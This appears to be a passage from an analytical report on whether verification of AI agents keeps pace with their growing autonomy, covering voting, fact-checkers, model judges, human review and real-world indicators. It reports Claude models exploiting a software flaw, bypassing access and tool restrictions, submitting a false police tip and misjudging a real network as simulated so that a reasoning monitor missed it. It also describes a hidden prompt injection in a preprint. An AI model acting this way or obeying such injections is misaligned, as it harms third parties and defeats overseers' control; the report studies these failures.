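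MAKER hands each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which is given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. With k set at 3, MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error.

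To see why so few votes are enough, let p be the chance that one vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with one another. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image swaps k more right votes for wrong ones than the other way round, so it is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

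$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance of getting through s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. For a model that is right 99 times in 100, over a million steps:

| Lead required (k) | Expected errors | Chance of no error | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,000 | almost 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | almost 0% | 2.04 |
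| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than this on the puzzle, which is why a lead of 3 sufficed.

If errors were independent, voting would let reliability keep pace with autonomy. Raising the required lead by one vote would cut errors by a factor of 99 and add only about one vote per step. A firm whose runs grew sevenfold a year would need to raise the lead by one only about every two years and four months.

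But voting makes matters worse on any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose a model answers some question correctly only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. Requiring the winning answer to lead by 4 votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 16%, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers it to 2%. If one step in 100,000 is like this, a million-step run will contain about ten of them, and about ten errors will remain however much voting is done. The chance of a run with no such step is about 1 in 22,000.

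Models share errors, even on a task as uniform as the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues would have expected at most one or two steps on which the first two votes were both wrong if errors were independent. They saw many more when they kept long or badly formatted answers, and fewer when they discarded them. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. In an earlier trial on 10,000 random steps, they had found none on which two runs both erred. That was reassuring about the average step, but a trial of that size has a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 steps.

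Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the question and using different models, either of which should make errors less alike. It is unclear how much this would help with office work, because different models learn from much of the same text. If most firms report by calendar year, most models may assume that this regulator does too.

Voting also needs small steps with answers that a program can compare. Two attempts at a long block of steps rarely match exactly, so voting on long blocks is expensive. At 99% accuracy, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula puts voting on blocks of 200 steps at about seven times the cost of voting on each step, and voting on blocks of 1,000 steps at about 23,000 times. In the puzzle, the researchers had defined the steps and supplied the strategy in advance. The haulage firm could probably have its agent vote on the litres in each invoice. Splitting "decide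 what the regulator wants" into a thousand small questions would be much harder, and voting would not catch a mistake in the split itself.

### Fact-checking against sources

A fact-checking program compares finished text with outside evidence. It splits the text into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. Then it searches the web or a set of documents, compares the results with the claim, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It can miss an error at any stage. If it separates "the fleet emitted 412 tonnes" from the dates in the same sentence, it may confirm the figure without checking the dates. If each of four stages correctly handles 95% of the false claims that reach it, the program flags about 81% of them.

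Some facts aren't in any document the fact-checker can search, such as which lorries the firm leased out in June. For others, the only documents it can search are wrong. If the agent took its conversion factor from an outdated page and the fact-checker finds the same page, it will mark the factor as supported.

Someone may also have written a document to mislead the checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, telling AI reviewers to ignore their other instructions and review the paper favourably. Anyone could put a similar instruction on a web page for a fact-checking program to read.

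The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, using AI to tell invented references from badly formatted ones. Retraction Watch reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A search before publication could have caught many of these references. The technology for catching such errors had improved over those years, but d includes only the checks that somebody runs in time.

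Checking whether a real source supports the sentence is harder but more useful, since the research agents audited in 2025 got between 40% and 80% of their citations right. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a report makes 300 claims, three of them false, and a fact-checker catches 80% of false claims but also flags 5% of true ones. It will flag about 17 claims, of which two or three are false, and a clerk can look at 17 claims in a morning. If a better model then makes a tenth as many false claims, the fact-checker will still raise about 15 false alarms per report, but only about one flag in 60 will be a real error, and the clerk may well stop looking. To remain useful, a fact-checker has to raise fewer false alarms as the model it checks improves.

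### Model judges

A model judge reads the record of an agent's run and decides whether anything went wrong. Unlike a fact-checker, it can catch errors in what the agent reports about its own work, such as a claim to have opened 48 invoices when the log shows 41. It also needs no answer key, so it can check almost any task that agents do.

Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges on 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake, if any. The best of them found the exact step where the first mistake occurred in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The judges were often close; GPT-5.5, for example, found the right step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps in 49%. All six models predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

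A firm deciding which reports to send back mainly needs to know whether a run failed. Rahman and colleagues score judges on this with F1, which combines the share of failures that a judge catches with the share of runs it flags that actually failed. The best F1 was 70% for software and 88% for terminal work, only slightly above the 68% and 86% that a judge would have scored by calling every run a failure. Those baseline scores are high because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs had failed.

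Their errors are easier to see as separate rates, which follow from the published figures:

| Judge | Failed software runs caught | Good software runs flagged | Failed terminal runs caught | Good terminal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

Either judge would help the haulage firm's clerk, but neither comes close to replacing her. Suppose the firm has 100 reports, 20 of them flawed, and the judges perform as they did on software. GPT-5.5 would flag about 60, including 16 of the flawed ones, while a random 60 would include about 12. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 20, including six flawed ones, while a random 20 would include about four.

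Training made a large difference. Rahman and colleagues trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 1,904 runs with a label on every step, and called the result Scout. It first learned to imitate worked explanations of the labels, then practised by reinforcement learning. Most steps are correct, and a judge that always answers "correct" would get half the reward for its step labels if that reward averaged its accuracy on good and bad steps. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead, so that judge gets nothing for its step labels on a failed run. On runs it had not seen, Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models they compared it with.

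Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The first result is impressive, especially since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts. It is also the most favourable of the three. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain is about seven or eight tasks, and most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work. The other two gains are modest, though Scout was not trained on any biological data.

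Like voting, choosing the best attempt can't help when every attempt is wrong. It also costs more. With five attempts per task, as in the terminal benchmark, the firm would pay for five emissions reports and use one. Success on the benchmark meant passing its own check, so these gains don't show whether Scout would detect a false statement that the check doesn't cover.

### Human review

People can notice errors that no other verifier checks for. The haulage firm's clerk knows about the leased lorries, remembers last year's letter from the regulator, and can ask whether the report answers the right question. How often people notice errors depends on what they are looking for and how much they have to read.

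The annotators in Rahman and colleagues' study were reading only to find mistakes. Two of them read each run, and their agreement on whether it contained a mistake was only 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since a little under half the runs contained mistakes, that score implies they disagreed about roughly one run in nine. In each of those cases, either one annotator was wrong or the run was ambiguous. A firm with a single reviewer would not discover such disagreements.

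A separate safety audit shows that people can overlook harmful actions when they are checking for something else. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions in the runs, such as deleting data or overwriting files. Human annotators had marked 54% of these actions as correct. They had been asked to decide whether a step led the agent away from solving its task, and deleting someone else's data to free disk space may not do that, so the labels don't necessarily reflect carelessness.

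Academic publishing offers a less controlled test. Papers with invented references have presumably got past their authors, and often editors and reviewers too. Retraction Watch covered one case in which three editors of an education journal published their own editorial with 31 references. At least nine pointed to articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher later retracted the editorial. Editors handle references for a living, and anyone could have checked these 31 in an afternoon. One case doesn't show how the average editor performs, but it does show that expertise doesn't prevent these errors when nobody checks the references.

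Human review gets worse as the amount of work grows. Reviewers get tired or fall into habit, which may be why Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command less often late in a session than early on. They also have less time for each step. If the clerk has an hour to check a report of 200 steps, she can spend 18 seconds on each. At 1,400 steps she has under three seconds, and at 9,800 she has about a third of a second. She will have to read a sample or a summary, which an agent may have written.

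Mathematicians have found a partial way round this. Instead of reading 13 million lines of Lean, they let the kernel check the inferences and read only the definitions and the final statement. The firm could split its work in the same way. Programs would compare the figures with the invoices, and the clerk would spend her hour on the few decisions that everything else depends on, such as the year, the list of lorries and the source of the conversion factor. This works only if the agent lists those decisions honestly and completely, and it can't list an assumption it never noticed it was making.

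### Whether longer runs are harder to check

If checking catches a smaller share of errors as runs get longer, undetected errors will grow faster than the number of steps. Whether this share falls probably depends on the verifier.

Proof checkers are almost as reliable on long proofs as on short ones, provided the statement being proved is the right one, though long proofs take more computing. Voting easily handles random errors in runs of any length, but the number of errors the voters share grows in proportion to the length of the run. If shared errors occur once in 100,000 steps, there will be ten in a million steps and 70 in seven million, and adding votes won't reduce them. Human review gets worse as the work grows unless reviewers get proportionately more time.

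Model judges may be worse at locating mistakes in longer runs, but the evidence is confounded. GPT-5.5 located the first mistake in 63% of failed biology runs, which averaged 12 steps, but in only 22% of failed software runs, which averaged 28. These runs differed in subject as well as length, and a longer run also has more steps that a judge could wrongly pick. Rahman and colleagues state that judges' guesses also land furthest from the mistake on the longest runs within each subject, but they give no figures for this in their draft. Even if that is so, a guess can miss by more steps in a run of 200 steps than in one of ten.

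They also conclude that detecting a failure, unlike locating it, doesn't get harder as runs get longer, because judges scored much better on terminal runs than on software runs of similar length. But comparing runs of similar length can't show whether length matters, and much of the difference in scores comes from the higher share of failures among terminal runs.

They could get a better answer from their data with little extra work. They have 541 failed terminal runs with a median of 24 steps, so splitting the runs at the median would give two groups of about 270. That is almost enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. The judges would need the same false-alarm rate in both groups, since a judge could catch every failure by flagging every run.

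A firm would learn more from an experiment on its own work. It could take finished reports of 50, 200 and 800 steps that a careful reviewer has found correct, plant one realistic error in each, such as a wrong year or an unopened invoice, and carry the error through to the later figures. It could then mix these with untouched reports and give them all to its usual verifiers without warning. If the true catch rate is 80% in short reports and 60% in long ones, about 80 altered reports of each length would usually be enough to detect the difference. The firm could run the test once with checking time in proportion to length and once with equal time for every report. If the catch rate holds steady in the first version but falls in the second, longer runs are no harder to check per step, and the firm only has to pay for more checking time. If it falls in both, more checking of the same kind won't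 be enough.

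## Signs that would show the trends separating

A firm can learn how well its checks work by planting errors in its own reports. Judging which forecast is coming true beyond a single firm requires rougher evidence, such as benchmark results, incident reports and court records. The usefulness of this evidence depends partly on how much the forecasts differ.

### The forecasts in numbers

Suppose agents' runs now average one undetected error each and become seven times as long every year. How that average changes depends on how fast the rate of undetected errors per step, e × (1 − d), falls.

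| Yearly fall in e × (1 − d) | Undetected errors per run after one year | After two years | Runs with none after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.4% |
| Sevenfold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Tenfold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 61% |

These rows are illustrations, not estimates. The threefold row is one version of the forecast that reliability will fall behind, and the other two rows are versions of the forecast that it will keep pace. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

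Under the third forecast, work that is easy to check follows the tenfold row and work that is hard to check follows the threefold row. If each kind makes up half of all runs, the average rises to 1.5 errors per run after one year and 3.0 after two. By then, 92% of the undetected errors are in the work that is hard to check. Someone who saw only the average would think that reliability was falling behind everywhere, and someone who looked only at software might think the problem was nearly over.

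Total errors can also rise while errors per run fall, if use grows fast enough. If the number of runs triples every year, 100 runs with 100 undetected errors become 900 runs after two years. These contain 4,900 errors in the threefold case, 900 in the sevenfold case and 441 in the tenfold case. Even in the most favourable case, a regulator would face more than four times as many errors as before.

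Reliability could keep pace more easily if run length grew more slowly. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task coding agents complete unsupervised doubles about twice a year, or roughly quadruples annually. If the error rate fell threefold each year, one error per run would become 1.3 after one year and 1.8 after two, instead of 5.4.

### Eight indicators

No single measurement covers n, e and d together, so the best available substitute is a set of partial ones.

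| Indicator | Latest reading | Movement that would signal divergence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 50% to 80% time horizons | Nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5; about 4 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The ratio keeps rising | A few failures on short tasks can change it a lot |
| Consistency at equal accuracy | 0.60 for GPT-5.5 at 63% accuracy; no newer model at the same accuracy | Newer models are no more consistent at the same accuracy | Consistent failure scores as well as consistent success |
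| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with 37% unanswered or partly correct; 22% and 10% for Claude Fable 5.1 | Wrong answers stop falling, or fall only because models answer less | Models may abstain in tests and guess at work |
| First mistakes that the best general-purpose judge locates | 27% in failed software runs, 32% in terminal runs | The share drops as runs lengthen | Longer runs offer more wrong steps to pick |
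| Runs that pass the scorer but fail on review | 0.3% to 1.2% of solved runs contained irreversible destructive actions | The share rises | Stricter reviewers find more |
| Share of agent actions that a person reviews | No direct figure; a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off | The share falls and automatic checks don't improve to match | Clicking "approve" is not reviewing |
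| Incidents per unit of use, and the delay in noticing them | Four incidents in about 481 million Anthropic transcripts; 81 days before police learned of a false tip | The rate or the delay rises | The rate depends heavily on what counts as use |
| Who bears the cost of errors | US courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible, whatever tool wrote it | Insurers exclude agents' errors, or vendors disclaim them, as firms delegate more | Insurers may fear one flaw that hits many clients more than they fear frequent errors |

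The trends may already be separating, since the ratio in the first row rose from about 4 to nearly 11 in less than a year, but two models are too few to settle this. When METR checked Claude Opus 4.6 by scoring all the short tasks as successes, the ratio fell by more than half. If the ratio had been climbing steadily, METR also would not have found such similar long-run trends at 50% and 80%.

The wrong-answer indicator remains useful even though models may have seen the public test questions. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in the current version, net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorised answers can't explain much of the improvement. They also can't explain why Gemini 4 Carbon declines so many questions.

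Testing whether models can locate the first mistake measures only part of d, and the score in the table covers only general-purpose judges. If specialised verifiers such as Scout improve quickly, a flat score for general-purpose judges won't matter much to firms that use the specialised ones.

### Agents on real websites

Benchmarks can show that divergence is likely, but only incidents show what gets through in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real systems:

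- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

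Most of these actions weren't factual errors, because an agent can evade a restriction without stating anything false. One submitted form clearly was a factual error. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them.

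The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter worked as a verifier by stopping the false statement before it could mislead a detective, but it didn't alert anyone who could have changed how the agent behaved.

A case like this is hard to put into a trend. We would need to know how many forms Claude had the chance to submit, how many it submitted wrongly, and how many of those Anthropic later found. If Claude had ten times as many chances this year as last year, five times as many wrong submissions would mean its error rate had halved.

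Anthropic's reports on cybersecurity tests show how much the choice of denominator matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

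In separate tests, Claude models broke into real systems because another testing partner had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 24,000. It then found a fourth incident, involving one more run, in transcripts the scan had missed. When it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no others as severe, which puts the rate at about one run in 69 million.

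All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. In many of the 481 million transcripts, the agent had no internet access and so could not have attacked anyone. The 43 runs are a much better guide to how Claude Mythos 5 behaves when it has a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards, but a poor guide to how it behaves when doing accounting work. An indicator based on incidents is meaningful only if the denominator counts opportunities for the same kind of failure and is defined the same way each year.

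The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. With delays like that, any count for the latest few months will be too low, and a worsening trend could look like an improvement. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents in one quarter and 15 in the next. If all of the first quarter's incidents but only 40% of the second's are known when someone draws the chart, it will show a fall from 10 to 6.

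Error counts can also fall because agents have fewer chances to make errors. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations after the October findings. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that fewer false tips from those evaluations next year would not show that Claude had become more reliable. The suspension is itself a sign of separation, because a developer that had wanted its agents to use the live web decided that it could not yet let them. If such restrictions spread, autonomy will grow more slowly, which will make it easier for reliability to keep pace.

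Giving different models the same test avoids most of these problems. Anthropic rebuilt one of the break-ins as a simulation and gave it to several models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop looks like progress, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on a real network.

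The original Mythos 5 incident also provides a small piece of evidence about d. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that on its own it would have missed this incident because it accepted the same false claim. That monitor caught the other incidents in the comparison, and Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this one.

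### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the largest public record of AI's factual errors in paid work. When a lawyer cites a nonexistent case in a brief, the other side can look for the case, and the judge may write about the error in a decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions from around the world.

The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, about three times as many, with 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

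The total can only go up, so new cases per year are more informative. Vaquill counted US entries that involve a lawyer:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, or 2.2 times as many as 2025. The year before, the number had risen fifteenfold. This much slower growth might mean that models invent fewer cases, that lawyers check more, or that some judges no longer bother to write about them.

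Charlotin's database counts decisions rather than errors, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, which matter most for unsupervised work. It also includes warnings and a few cases of unconfirmed AI use. Vaquill found that only 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The number of decisions is roughly a product of three things:

$$\text{decisions} = \text{AI-assisted filings} \times \text{share with an invented citation} \times \text{share that lead to a decision}$$

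Suppose lawyers and litigants make 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and 10% of those lead to a decision. The database gains 200 entries. The next year they make 300,000 such filings and only 1% contain an invented case, but judges and opponents are more alert, so 20% of those lead to a decision. The database gains 600 entries. The annual count has tripled even though the error rate has halved and judges and opponents are catching twice the share of errors.

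The real values of all three are unknown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This suggests that use is rising, but someone who uses AI for one memo and someone who uses it for every brief both count as users. The percentage can also rise by only four more points, while the number of filings per user could keep growing for years.

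Experiments can measure the middle term directly. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had models write the kinds of documents that had got people into trouble in court, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models also cited more cases per document. If errors are independent, a brief with 10 citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-5.1's rate, and a brief with 20 has a 74% chance.

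In this one task, n rose and e didn't fall, as we would expect if the trends were separating. The result is only a warning about one family of models, because GPT-5.1 is about a year old and OpenAI's newer models hallucinate far less often on other tests. Running the same prompts through GPT-6.2 Astra would quickly show whether the warning still holds.

Giving a model access to case law doesn't guarantee accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that search for sources before answering. The systems they tested are now old.

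Research on science papers offers a better way to measure errors in real filings. Some citations failed to match any known work long before language models existed, because people mistype titles and databases have gaps. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate from those years as a baseline and treats any later excess as a sign of invented references. If 2% of citations had no match before and 2.5% have none now, AI probably invented about 0.5% of all citations. This estimate includes invented references that no reader questioned, and nobody has to decide which individual citations are fake.

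Researchers could do the same with court filings. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million, and it keeps a large archive of federal court records. A random sample of briefs from each year since 2020 would show whether invented citations are becoming more common. Researchers would learn little about state courts, where most cases are filed, until those courts' records are easier to collect.

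Even a falling rate of invented cases could be misleading. If law firms routinely look up citations, fake cases will disappear from the database, but briefs will still cite real cases that don't support the point. Charlotin already labels entries as fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases, so a shift from the first label towards the third would be an early sign of this.

Courts are supposed to catch errors, but some have let them through. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. The State*, a case in Georgia, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on AI. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and barred a lawyer from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

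### Who pays for the errors

Promises to pay for an agent's mistakes are a useful indicator because whoever makes one has a reason to estimate those mistakes honestly. So far, the clearest evidence comes from the same court cases, where the user pays. Vaquill notes that under US court rules and professional guidance, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool wrote it. Of the US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

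Buying a specialised tool doesn't change this. About 30 to 40 of the entries name a product made for lawyers. In one such case, a federal appeals court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." The order doesn't settle whether a vendor might later reimburse its customer, but a lawyer can't rely on reimbursement when deciding how much to check.

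Insurance prices would be a more general sign. Suppose an insurer charges the haulage firm £10 per emissions report and pays out £2,000 if the agent files a false one. To break even before its own costs, the insurer must expect to pay out on no more than one report in 200. If it charges £40 for the same cover a year later, after the agent has taken on longer jobs, it probably expects up to four times as many claims. If the price stayed level while the jobs became seven times as long, that would be good evidence that reliability was keeping pace.

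Insurers see only errors that lead to claims, though, so a wrong year that nobody notices doesn't affect the price of coverage. They also worry about many customers claiming at once. If 5,000 firms use the same model and it misreads a new regulation, all 5,000 might claim in the same month. An insurer could refuse to cover agents for that reason even if errors were rare, so a refusal would be weaker evidence that the trends are separating than a rising price would be.

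A vendor whose warranty only refunds a month's subscription after a serious mistake risks very little, and may offer it mainly to attract customers. A promise to pay the customer's actual loss would be much stronger evidence that the vendor expects few errors, especially if it covered jobs that nobody had reviewed. If vendors advertised longer unsupervised runs while narrowing what they would pay for, that would suggest they expected more errors than their advertising implied.

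### What would move first

The share of work people review would probably change first. A firm can cut its reviews in an afternoon, and the testers who approved commands in Anthropic's experiment became less careful within one session. Errors would then get through at once but might go unnoticed for months. Court decisions take longer still, because someone has to file a brief, someone else has to challenge it, and a judge has to rule. Insurance prices would usually change last because insurers need a record of claims, though they can exclude a poorly understood risk much sooner.

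Benchmark results come out at about the same time as new models, so firms can use them to spot trouble before handing work over to those models. The most worrying early sign would be longer runs and fewer reviews without any increase in the share of errors that verifiers catch. A firm that waited for incidents to confirm the problem might wait most of a year.

For most kinds of work, nobody yet publishes how many steps agents take between human checks, or audits of runs that nobody reviewed. Three other figures are missing too:

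- how many chances agents have to take risky actions on live systems, as a denominator for incidents;
- how many court filings AI helped to write;
- how long each known error went unnoticed.

The audits would best distinguish between the forecasts, and they needn't be large. If undetected errors rose from 1.0 to 2.3 per run, as in the threefold case, thoroughly checking about 15 random runs in each of the two years would usually be enough to detect the rise. If errors fell from 1.0 to 0.7 per run, as in the tenfold case, detecting the improvement would take about 150 runs a year. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that the auditors miss none. Each run in the second year would take about seven times as long to check.
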